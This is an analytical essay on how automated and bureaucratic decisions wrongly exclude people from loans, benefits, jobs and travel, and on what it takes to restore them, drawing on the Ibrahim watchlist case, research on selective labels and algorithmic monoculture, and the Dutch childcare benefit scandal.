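A rule may also be one of many that the evidence supports equally well. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally accurate models on the same data, and 30 of them would accept Joan. Either her record justifies a loan by the lender's own standard or it doesn't, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. If the lender uses one of the 70 that refuse her, it owes her some reason for choosing that model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to learn how much such models disagree about them. They prove that several standard explanation techniques, by contrast, can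 show at most that a model errs somewhere near an applicant's case, which is not enough to overturn the applicant's own refusal.

Contesting authority means denying that the organisation has the right to decide the matter, or to decide it this way. Ines could accept that two recorded wages look suspicious and still argue that the law doesn't allow the city to use tax records to stop her allowance. South African grant applicants won with this kind of argument when the High Court struck down the regulations that authorised automated bank checks, though the government has appealed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that the provider of a system should not decide which disputes reviewers may hear, and that reviewers need guaranteed access to the record. This matters particularly for challenges to authority, because a lender's complaints desk can correct an entry but is unlikely to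 rule that the lender had no right to decide.

The effect of a successful challenge also depends on what was challenged. If Joan proves that she paid on time, she gets her loan, although copies of the false entry may survive in other databases. If she gets the address points abolished, everyone the lender scores may benefit. A successful challenge to the decision-maker's authority can undo even decisions that were right on the facts.

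Huang and Grote would reserve the term "contestability" for disputes about individual decisions. They treat the use of the model as a whole as a question of justification, which the institution and its experts have to answer. This makes sense for statistical reliability, which few applicants can assess. But Joan can argue without statistics that moving house for a job is a poor reason to refuse her a loan, and she may be the first to notice the problem.

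### What institutions mean by contestability

In 2019 the Australian government consulted on an AI ethics framework that included a right to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed the idea. Some respondents valued contestability in itself, and others valued it as a means to fairness or accountability. Respondents broadly agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful organisations.

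Many respondents found the government's wording too narrow and wanted people to also be able to challenge the system's design, training data and decision rules. Yet most proposed familiar procedures, such as a complaint to the organisation followed by an appeal to an ombudsman, regulator or court. These procedures suit disputes about the facts of one person's case better than disputes about training data, which individuals rarely see. Some submissions therefore proposed group actions and independent audits. An AI forum run by the accountancy firm KPMG argued that victims alone should not have to expose problems. National Australia Bank worried that human reviewers would be biased and inconsistent.

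Most of the submissions came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what institutions are prepared to offer than of what people want after a refusal.

### Objections to algorithmic recourse

Critics complain that algorithmic recourse makes the excluded person do all the work, even when the system is at fault. An experiment by Ustun and colleagues shows how a lender's choice of training data can add to that work. They trained one credit model on people of all ages and another on the same data without anyone under 35. To be accepted, the typical young adult whom the first model refused had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles, compared with 66 under the second model.

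Defenders can answer that people bear this burden whether or not anyone measures it, and that measuring it lets lenders see which models are unreasonable. Advice also helps people plan. Without it, Joan would have to guess whether to save, move or look for a better job. This is a good answer when the refusal was correct, but it doesn't help someone whose record is wrong.

Advice can also go out of date. If the lender raises its pass mark to 7 while Joan is waiting, she will reach 6 after two years and be refused again. "Robust" recourse tries to prevent this by building in a margin, for example by telling her to wait three years. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested such methods on 39 datasets and found that more reliable advice tended to push people further towards the typical behaviour of the majority and to demand more unequal effort from different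 groups. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) found that assuming more limited changes to the model can greatly reduce the effort needed to follow robust advice, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, though this helps Joan only if the lender's changes really are limited.

Ganesh and colleagues propose that the lender share the burden by training several equally good models when it updates its system, then using the one under which the most past advice still works. If each model has a 50% chance of accepting Joan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three will accept her is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The real benefit is smaller, because the lender has to use one model for everybody and the model that suits Joan may fail someone else. In their tests, choosing among 10 or 100 models helped most where the advice had been moderately reliable and did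 little where it had almost always failed. The approach also does not bind other lenders.

Finally, advice may teach people to game the score. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for programming jobs. The company could advise applicants to take a master's degree, which would make them better programmers, or to post more code on the website GitHub, which they can fake with a program. If many of them fake it, GitHub activity stops predicting skill, and the company's next model gives it no weight. Applicants who followed the advice honestly then lose out too.

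König and colleagues simulated this with data on college grades. After the model was refitted, acceptances fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed standard advice, but did not fall among people who had been advised to make only changes that improve the outcome itself. The researchers had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving the outcome, so the size of the drop does not predict what would happen in practice, but the simulation shows that advice can stop working because people follow it.

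Ustun and colleagues warned that helping someone get a loan she can't repay may harm her. In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) add that advice calculated from the model alone may fail when a human expert makes the final decision, because the expert may see that nothing important has changed.

The defenders' best reply is to recommend only changes that make the applicant more likely to repay. More income would probably help Joan repay a loan. Staying at the same address for two more years might not, and she might turn down a better-paid job elsewhere to protect her score. But giving such advice requires knowing what causes people to repay, and König and colleagues accept that full causal knowledge is rare. Correcting a false entry doesn't require that knowledge, because the lender only has to find out whether Joan paid.

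## Why a wrongful exclusion lasts and spreads

Suppose Joan's lender finds out that she paid on time and corrects her file. A second lender that copied the file last month still has the missed payment on record. Copying is one way a wrongful exclusion can outlast the mistake behind it. A refusal can also prevent evidence that it was wrong from appearing, several organisations can rely on the same faulty model, and an agency can treat an unanswered letter as proof.

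### A form filled in backwards

*Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* is an unusually well-documented case of a flag that spread. Judge William Alsup set out his findings after a trial in California, and the U.S. Department of Justice reproduced them in an appendix to a later filing.

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian architect, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University. In November 2004 an FBI agent, Kevin Kelley, filled in a form to put her on several watchlists. A later trial never established why. The form listed six databases, and agents had to tick the ones the person should *not* go into. Kelley ticked the ones he wanted. He had meant to put her on lists for extra airport screening and State Department visa checks, and on lists shared with Canada and Australia. Instead, he put her on the no-fly list and a border inspection list.

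In January 2005 airline staff in San Francisco found her name on the no-fly list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Officials quickly realised she did not belong on the list and removed her. She flew to a conference in Hawaii the next day, and then home to Malaysia.

That correction covered one list, and her name stayed in the central Terrorist Screening Database, which supplied the others. Meanwhile, a State Department official had a stack of visas to revoke because of entries from the FBI's gang and terrorism office. The official admitted that the files held "virtually no derogatory information". There was no time to ring every agent to find out why the FBI was interested in each person, so the official decided to treat the opening of an investigation as a sign that the person might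 be ineligible. Ibrahim's visa was in the stack, and the department revoked it on 31 January. When the consular chief in Kuala Lumpur asked about the case, a colleague explained that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa.

The department then added its own warning for any officer who handled a future application from her. An agent's interest had led to a revoked visa, and the revocation to a new warning, which nobody would remove by deleting her name from the no-fly list. In March she tried to fly back to see a thesis adviser who was very ill, and airline staff turned her away. (Kelley had wanted her on the visa list anyway, so she might have lost the visa even if he had filled in the form correctly.)

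She complained through the official procedure. A year later the government replied that it had corrected its records where it found this was warranted, without saying whether hers had been wrong. By then she had sued. In February 2006 an official asked for her to be removed from every watchlist because the case was closed and she had no link to terrorism. The government took her out of the central database that September, put her back in March 2007 and took her out again in May. At the trial, nobody explained why she had been put back or showed that all the agencies that had received her name had deleted it.

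Kelley learned of his mistake in September 2013, when her lawyers questioned him under oath. At the trial that December, the government conceded that she had never been a threat. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, missed her flight from Kuala Lumpur after officials matched her to a record in the same central database. Officials added her citizenship to the record the next day.

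Alsup ruled in January 2014 that the government had denied Ibrahim due process. He pointed out that a correction in the central database would not automatically remove data already sent to other agencies, and compared the result to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the government to search all its watchlists and either delete the 2004 entries or mark them as wrong in the paragraph where they appeared. Officials had to swear to the steps they had taken for each list. They also had to tell Ibrahim that she had been off the no-fly list since 2005, which provision had barred her from getting a visa, and that she could apply for a waiver. Neither side appealed, according to a later order in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland et al*.

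In 2019, an appeals court noted that despite the order she had still not been able to return to the United States. Copying cannot explain all of this, since the government had refused her visas in 2009 and 2013 based on classified information unrelated to Kelley's form. Alsup read the information and concluded that, if accurate, it justified the refusals.

Her case shows why a flag is so much easier to spread than to withdraw. The central database supplied eight watchlists. If a correction had a 90% chance of reaching each of them, independently of the others, it would reach all eight only 43% of the time. Even then, it would not reverse decisions that officials had already made because of the flag. Hers was not the only bad record. A 2007 audit examined 105 watchlist records and found errors or inconsistencies in 38% of them, and a review that ended the same year concluded that the no-fly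 list should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230.

SAVE, the American citizenship check, carries out-of-date Social Security entries into decisions about who may vote in much the same way.

### Refusals that leave no evidence

Ibrahim at least knew that she was not a terrorist and could eventually prove that the government had no reason to think she was. A person who is refused a loan because a model predicts that she won't repay it cannot prove the prediction wrong, since she has no loan to repay.

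Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the known outcome of a past case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives hiring as another example, because an employer sees how well people do the job only if it hires them.

Suppose a lender's model gives recent immigrants a 50% chance of repaying, when in fact 80% of them would repay. The lender requires a 75% chance, so it refuses them all. A year later, it checks the model's predictions and finds that the loans it made turned out much as predicted. It has no results for immigrants, so retraining the model on the new data does not correct the 50% estimate.

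If the model had made the opposite mistake, predicting an 80% chance of repayment for a group in which only half would repay, the lender would have lent to them and soon noticed the defaults. The lender therefore tends to correct mistakes that lose it money but not those that wrongly exclude people.

Suppose the lender accepts ten of the immigrants at random, and eight repay. If the model's 50% were right, eight or more would repay only about 5.5% of the time. That is a good reason to doubt the model, though ten loans are too few to be sure. Even with a true rate of 80%, fewer than eight of the ten would repay about a third of the time. If the lender made 20 loans and 16 people repaid, the chance of a result at least that high under the model's 50% would be about 0.6%. The lender learns nothing about whether immigrants would have repaid by refusing them, however many it refuses.

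Retraining can even make a model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Retraining on these successes alone pushes the model to the most extreme setting available, although it has no data on anyone else.

Lenders know that these outcomes are missing. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", a set of methods many lenders use to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. Some of these methods extrapolate from accepted applicants, so they work best when accepted and refused applicants are alike. A lender that has never accepted a recent immigrant is still largely guessing how one would behave. Testing the model only on approved applicants won't reveal the problem. *Bridging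 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that such tests systematically misrepresent a credit model's accuracy and fairness across all applicants.

Researchers also have difficulty finding out how excluded people would have done. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studied résumé-screening software that sometimes selects applicants who don't look best on past data, in order to learn how such applicants perform. The hiring firm's records had interview results only for the applicants it had interviewed.

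Benefits agencies have less excuse than lenders for not knowing whether they have excluded people wrongly. A lender can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, because it never made the loan. But whether a family claiming child benefit lives in Britain doesn't depend on HMRC's decision, so an agency can find out by checking some of the people it has excluded.

A lender could also learn from its competitors. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proposes combining data from several decision-makers, since someone refused by one might have been accepted by another, which would then have a record of the outcome, such as whether a loan was repaid. This works only if the decision-makers differ in whom they accept.

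### Five lenders with one model

Suppose people who would repay a loan each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse a given person is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a model and so refuse the same people, the chance is one in ten.

| | Independent mistakes | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
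| Refused by no lender | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| Refused by one to four | 40,950 | 0 |
| Refused by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

Both cases produce 50,000 wrongful refusals, and no lender would see a change in its own error rate. Fewer people receive a refusal under the shared model. But almost everyone in the left-hand column can get a loan by trying another lender, while 10,000 people in the right-hand column can't get one anywhere.

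Something like this happened to Kyle Behm, the American job applicant with bipolar disorder. Firms repeatedly rejected him before he learned that they all used the same hiring test. Firms may have good reasons to use the same test. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms, each choosing between a private algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Each firm may do better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but together they may hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own.

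In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the effect by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. A result of 1 means no clustering, and the five lenders with one model would score 10,000. In experiments with credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their overall error rates were nearly identical. The clustering was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it. Building several systems on one large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in image tests it produced less clustering than training each system from scratch.

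Those tests took place in a laboratory, but *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. Applicants play online games, and a model for each job compares their play with that of people already in that job. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. On average, the models rejected 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were rejected for all four, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have produced about 3%. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected for all ten, also more than chance would produce. The company reuses game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against an applicant with every client during that time.

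For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms that did not share a single screening company. The share of applicants whom every firm ignored was about what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is useful, but it probably makes shared screening look worse than it is. The economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing, so the firms had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so employers that shared nothing would still all reject some of the same people.

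A simulation that ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models was more encouraging, with every applicant recommended by at least 52 models. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. Applicants would have to apply for 25 to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

Buying from different suppliers may do little to stop firms from rejecting the same people. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) adds that the models' biases are also correlated, and that this leads to unequal rates of total exclusion. Greater accuracy may not help much either.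 *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that improving individual models mostly left the clustering of errors in place.

This research shows that rejections tend to fall on the same people, so wrongful rejections probably do too. It does not show how many of the people rejected everywhere were wrongly rejected.

### When arbitrary refusals become wrong

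The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who worked on both of the studies by Bommasani and colleagues, and the law professor Deborah Hellman have argued that clustering changes the moral question. Suppose one employer hires only people who wear purple shoelaces. This is silly, but they think it does not wrong the applicants it turns away. An employer has no duty to them to pursue its own interests efficiently. (It would wrong them if it discriminated by race or broke a promise about how it would choose.)

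If every employer in an industry uses software that selects for purple shoelaces, people with brown ones lose access to a whole area of life. Creel and Hellman hold that an exclusion this large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that does predict good work may not justify a severe exclusion. In their view, the remedy should address the uniform use of a rule across employers rather than the rule's arbitrariness.

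In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan (2026) say they think critics have exaggerated the danger of firms sharing an algorithm. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be unemployed however the firms choose. A person rejected by one firm also won't necessarily be rejected by every other firm that uses the same algorithm, because once the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate, the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice. In their example with three candidates and two firms, if all rankings are equally likely, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up without a job, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

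They also doubt that a shared algorithm would keep the same people out of work for years, because any decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent performance. And they think discrimination would be easier to find and remove with only one algorithm to inspect.

This reply is strong for jobs, where one person's rejection usually means that somebody else is hired, but weaker for loans and benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if each firm takes everyone above a fixed score. Lenders often work roughly like that, and so do benefits whose rules entitle everyone who qualifies. When the city refuses Ines her allowance, the money doesn't go to someone else. The point about change over time also assumes that the records are right. Joan can gain a qualification, but she can't fix a wrongly recorded missed payment by changing her behaviour.

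Creel and Hellman's argument applies to governments. A worker whom one employer rejects arbitrarily can apply to another, but Ines has only one city to ask for a housing allowance, so a single arbitrary refusal excludes her completely, with no sharing required. The city also owes her the allowance under its own rules, whereas an employer choosing among applicants usually doesn't owe any of them the job.

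### When silence counts as an answer

Agencies have to decide what happens when nobody replies. On the FBI's form, an agent who ticked nothing would by default have sent the person's name to every appropriate database. Revoking visas first and resolving the issues later was also a default, because it left Ibrahim to apply again and show that she qualified. HMRC used a similar default for child benefit claimants who did not reply, as Texas did for flagged voters who did not reply.

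An agency needs some default for people who don't reply, because those who know they are ineligible may never answer. But failure to reply is weaker evidence of ineligibility than it looks. In the earlier example of 100,000 claimants, the test flagged 4,900 eligible people and 1,800 ineligible ones. Suppose the agency writes to all of them, and 10% of the eligible and 90% of the ineligible fail to reply. If it ends the claims of everyone who doesn't reply, it ends 2,110 claims, and 490 of them (23%) belong to eligible people.

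If an agency stops payments before asking questions, silence may become even weaker evidence that a claimant is ineligible. People without money lose their phones and move in with relatives, and they may not be able to pay for copies of documents. If this doubled the share of eligible people who failed to reply, 38% of the claims ended for silence would belong to eligible people. Stopping the money might also prompt some people to answer, as HMRC hoped. An agency would have to measure which effect was larger, which it can't do if it records every silent claimant as ineligible.

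A wrongful exclusion can even make someone ineligible. Without her allowance, Ines falls behind with the rent and her landlord evicts her. The allowance is only for tenants, so the city can now correctly refuse her when she applies again. Anyone who opens her file later will see one claim that ended for lack of proof and a second from someone who did not qualify.

Ibrahim's exclusion also made it harder for her to challenge the decision. She needed a visa to attend her own trial and could not get one. Her lawyers worked without pay, hoping to recover their fees from the government. When they took evidence from officials, they met more than 200 objections and instructions not to answer. They claimed almost $294,000 in expenses alone. The trial court cut their fees by nearly 90%, and an appeals court did not order a recalculation until 2019. Few people on a watchlist could find lawyers willing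 to work on these terms.

### Blacklists and gossip

People spread false accusations long before they had databases. A New York mother lost her benefits because of a landlady's false report, and employers have passed round the names of troublemakers. Kelley's mistake was a human one, and a human official decided to revoke the visa without finding out why the entry had been made. Human decision-makers can also agree merely because they share prejudices.

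Human decision-makers agree less completely, however. The 2022 paper by Bommasani and colleagues cites a study in which about a fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. This was bad for Black applicants, but it left them many employers who were less biased. Gossip also becomes vaguer as it travels, and the person who hears it may know the source and discount it. The consular chief in Kuala Lumpur did ask questions about Ibrahim. An airline's computer that finds a name on the no-fly list does not check who put it there, and a copied entry looks exactly as reliable as the original.

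One advantage of databases over gossip is that people can search them. No judge could have made a whole neighbourhood forget what the landlady said, but Alsup could order officials to go through their watchlists one by one and swear that they had corrected each entry.

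## What it takes to restore a legitimate state

Five years after Judge Alsup ordered officials to correct their watchlists, Ibrahim still could not return to the United States. Restoring a wrongfully excluded person to a legitimate state takes more than correcting a record, and people disagree about what that state is. It could be the position the person was in before the exclusion, or the position they would be in now if it had never happened. It could also be a relationship in which the agency is again justified in making decisions about them.

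### A factory, a theory of property and a question of authority

The best-known legal standard comes from a dispute over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów, in Upper Silesia, which Poland took over in 1922 in breach of a treaty. In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and re-establish the situation that would probably have existed without it. If Poland could not return the factory, it had to pay what it was worth, plus damages for any remaining loss. The judges asked experts what the factory had been worth on the day Poland took it, and what it would have been worth by 1928 if its owners had kept it. The two figures could differ a good deal, because the owners might have expanded the business.

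The philosopher Robert Nozick applied a similar standard to property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received justly from someone else. When someone has broken those rules, his principle of rectification calls for an estimate of what people would own if the injustice had not happened. If several outcomes were possible, the estimate can weight each by its probability.

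The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that such estimates depend on choices nobody made. A family with more money might have saved it or gambled it away, and there may be no fact about which they would have done. The objection gets stronger with time. Working out where a family would be if it had been paid is fairly easy after three months of missed payments, but mostly guesswork after ten years.

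The third account concerns authority. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that bureaucracies adopted safeguards, such as a chance to challenge a decision, because officials are fallible. When an agency wrongly excludes someone, these safeguards have failed her, and repaying the money does not repair them. She also needs to know what went wrong and to have some assurance that the agency has fixed the cause and will hear her next time. On this account, she does not have to forgive or trust the agency; she only needs to have good reason to accept its decisions now.

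### One family after a year without income

Suppose Marek and Lidia have two children and live on income support of €1,500 a month. On 1 January the agency stops paying because a data match has wrongly linked Marek to the job of another man with the same name. It admits the mistake on 31 December.

When the payments stopped, the family had €500 in savings, a car worth €3,000, a rented flat and no debts. They got through the year on €11,500, which came from the savings, the hurried sale of the car for €2,000 and loans of €9,000. They now owe another €1,500 in interest. Their landlord evicted them in October. Marek also gave up a place on a training course for new bus drivers. Six in ten people who finish it find work, and from July he might have earned €500 a month more than the benefit.

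The elder child turned 18, which would have cut the benefit to €1,300 a month from September even without the mistake. The family should therefore have received €17,200 over the year.

| | Returning them to the position before | Putting them in the position without the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the debts | €10,500 | €10,500 |
| Replacing the savings and the car | €3,500 | €3,500 |
| Food, heating and other things they went without | €0 | €5,700 |
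| Marek's expected extra earnings | €0 | €1,800 |
| Total | €14,000 | €21,500 |
| Monthly benefit from now on | €1,500 | €1,300 |

Restoring the family's earlier position costs less than paying the arrears, because it doesn't compensate them for the year they went without payments. It also commits the agency to paying €200 a month more than the rules now allow. If the agency pays only the arrears, as agencies usually do, the family ends up €4,300 worse off than they would have been without the wrongful decision.

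The €1,800 is a weighted average of two possible outcomes. Marek would have earned either €3,000 more or nothing more, so the sum is certain to be too low or too high for him. Neither column includes the old flat, because the landlord has let it to someone who did nothing wrong.

The agency could transfer the full €21,500 with a one-line letter and keep running the match that confused Marek with the other man. That would meet the Chorzów standard as far as money goes, but Marek would have no reason to accept the agency's next decision. Alternatively, it could fix the match, explain the mistake and promise to ring him before stopping any future payment, but leave the family €10,500 in debt. The agency has to pay the full amount and make these changes.

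### The record, the decision, the consequences and the person's standing

The family's exclusion has four parts, and an agency can correct one without correcting the others. The record is the entry that gives Marek another man's job. The decision is the agency's refusal to pay. The consequences include the debts and the eviction. The family's standing is whether the agency, and anyone it has informed, regards them as people with a right to support or as suspected cheats. When HMRC paid arrears of child benefit, for example, it reversed its decisions but did little about their consequences.

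A repair to the decision can take two legal forms. If the agency ends the suspension from now on (*ex nunc*), Marek and Lidia will get January's payment, but last year's suspension remains legally valid, so they can't claim arrears. If the agency or a court cancels the suspension from the start (*ex tunc*), the law treats it as though it had never existed. The agency then owes the family €17,200, and any later decision that relied on the suspension, such as a refusal of free school meals, may lose its legal basis too. Somebody still has to find the school meals decision and reverse it, because even cancellation from the start changes only legal effects.

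Claimants do not always benefit when a decision is cancelled retroactively. If an agency has overpaid an honest person, cancelling her award retroactively puts her in debt, whereas ending it from now on means she does not have to repay what she has already spent.

When agencies reverse a decision, they often don't restore the person's standing. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether removing Yonas Fikre from the no-fly list had made his lawsuit moot. Fikre, an American citizen, said that FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the list and offered to help him get off it if he informed on members of his mosque in Oregon. He refused, and later sued. In 2016 the government took him off the list and argued that there was nothing left to decide. An official declared that Fikre would not be put back on it "based on the currently available information".

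The Court unanimously let the case continue. A defendant who stops the conduct that led to a lawsuit can end the case only by showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to happen again. The government had never disclosed why it listed Fikre, so he did not know what he had to avoid doing to keep flying, and the government could list him again if he did the same things, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the listing had been unlawful. The government had removed Fikre from the list, but it still maintained that it had followed its procedures and did not accept that listing him had been a mistake.

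### When the rule itself was unjust

Marek's case is simple in one respect, because the agency applied a sound rule but had a fact wrong. If the rule itself was unjust, returning someone to their position before the exclusion may not be worth much, because they were already living under that rule. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal raises this problem.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the amount later. For years, when a parent broke even a minor condition, officials cancelled the benefit from the start and reclaimed all of it. In 2015 a court upheld a demand for €27,554 from parents who had €77.32 outstanding, according to NL Times' *Courts failed to protect victims in childcare allowance scandal, judges say* (2021). A group of judges later reviewed 16,753 childcare benefit cases from 2010 to 2019. Courts ruled for the parents in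 23.2% of them, but the appeals court then usually ruled against those parents.

The authority used a risk model to score applications and sent those with high scores for manual checks. It treated dual nationality and foreign origin as signs of possible fraud, as IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* explains. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found the use of nationality unlawful. A high score led officials to look for mistakes, and the recovery rule then turned a small mistake into a ruinous debt, such as €27,554. A parent who had made the same mistake kept her benefit if nobody opened her file.

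In 2015 the court applied the rule as judges then understood it, so the demand for €27,554 was correct and there was no wrong to put right. In October 2019 the highest administrative court changed its interpretation and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. Under that interpretation, the parents might have owed about €77. An estimate of where they would be "without the wrong" therefore depends on whether the wrong was a misuse of the rule or the rule itself.

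A method of restoration needs a view about justice to determine what should be restored. Nozick thought it unjust to tax some people to support others, so his theory would hardly justify restoring a state benefit. One can still use his method with a different view of what people are owed.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on Creel and Hellman to distinguish two ways a decision can be arbitrary. Officials may apply a rule inconsistently, or the rule may have no good reason behind it. Applying the Dutch rule to every parent in the country would have removed the inconsistency but made the scandal larger. The chapter adds that debating fair distribution inside a fundamentally unjust institution is at best a waste of time. That goes too far for people who need money, such as parents facing bailiffs, who benefit from a refund even if the tax authority has not yet reformed.

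The Dutch government chose a broad baseline. It recognises parents as victims if officials treated them with bias, applied the law too harshly, or wrongly labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Some of the parents with this label did owe the money, and the authority wronged them by refusing them a payment plan. Without that refusal, they would have had the same debt but more time to pay it.

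### The Dutch review of 69,000 applications

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied to the recovery operation, which had recognised 43,753 of them (63%) as victims, according to *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, a progress report by the responsible junior minister (Palmen, 2026). Each applicant first got a quick check. In the full review that followed, a caseworker went through the records year by year and listened to the parent's account.

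Recognised parents get back the benefit that the authority wrongly reclaimed. They also get 25% of the amount they lost for material harm, and €500 for every half-year between the first adverse notice and the review's decision. A parent who lost €20,000 and waited 12 years gets an additional €5,000 for material harm and €12,000 for the time. Each further year of delay costs the state €1,000 per parent. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000 in total.

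The average award was about €40,400, but around 60% of recognised parents got exactly €30,000, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house. The full review did not raise the payment for most people, but it had a much greater effect on who got paid. About 14,800 parents, a third of those recognised, had failed the quick check and were recognised only at the full review.

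The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the government expected a final total of no more than €11.6 billion. The awards described so far account for about €1.7 billion. The operation also clears debts, funds help from municipalities, makes payments to children and former partners, and employs the staff who decide the claims. It has been slow. Judges ordered it to decide by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines (79%).

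Parents who had lost a home, a job or their health could claim for further damage. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and some 3,300 had received compensation. One commission, which worked out each person's actual loss, had about 9,000 people waiting and could help around 900 a year, Palmen told the Dutch upper house in a letter (Eerste Kamer, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). At that rate, clearing the queue would take ten years, but Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) estimated 15 years.

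The government therefore stopped sending the commission new cases and directed parents to two quicker routes, one online and one run by a foundation. Both offer a fixed sum for each kind of loss and usually assume that reclaiming the benefit caused the loss. A parent who finds the offer too low can ask for an individual calculation, but she must show that the reclaiming plausibly caused her losses. She may receive less than the original offer and cannot go back to it.

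These routes are also slow. The foundation was settling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to reach 675 for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller* reported that the online route had about 2,300 users in July, of whom 75 had settled. In October the government again told parliament that the 2027 target was at risk, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026).

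### What the Dutch state could not give back

These schemes cannot repair all the harm or give families back the years they lost. In a debate in March 2026, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Hersteloperatie kinderopvangtoeslag* (2026), the MP Ergin cited research on some 3,500 children whom the authorities had taken from affected families, of whom only 5% had gone home. The figure does not show how many would have stayed with their parents without the debts, and that may now be impossible to establish. Ergin also described a woman who had run a dry-cleaning business for 12 years. Her vehicles were seized in 2016, and the business stopped the next year. Other families' children had taken out student loans to buy food, and the state could pay off those loans.

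Courts are still working out what the state owes to the children of affected parents. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one mother. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court accepted that liability to a parent does not automatically extend to her children, because the benefit rules protect the applicant. But it found that the authority, which had reclaimed large sums over eight years and deducted them from the family's other benefits, could have foreseen the serious hardship that followed and should have considered the children's interests. The court called the case exceptional, so the ruling may help few others. On 3 December three MPs questioned the government about it (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank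 Den Haag*).

Another family's case raised the opposite worry, that the state had paid too much. In the scandal, officials had often cut a benefit because a parent had not answered a letter. Caseworkers in the recovery operation instead believed parents who said that no letter had come, if they could find no copy. The government chose this rule in 2020, when it thought the old records were incomplete. In 2024 officials got concrete information about a database of letters sent and replies received.

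In June 2026 a court rejected a claim by three children whose family had already received €718,250. The state had used the database to show that it had sent the letters, and the court found that the children had not proved any unlawful act. The children could still appeal. In a reply to MPs, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Eerenberg (Financiën)* (2026), Eerenberg stressed that the judges had not ruled on whether the compensation was due, and that proof that a letter was sent does not show how a parent responded. The government will not reclaim the money.

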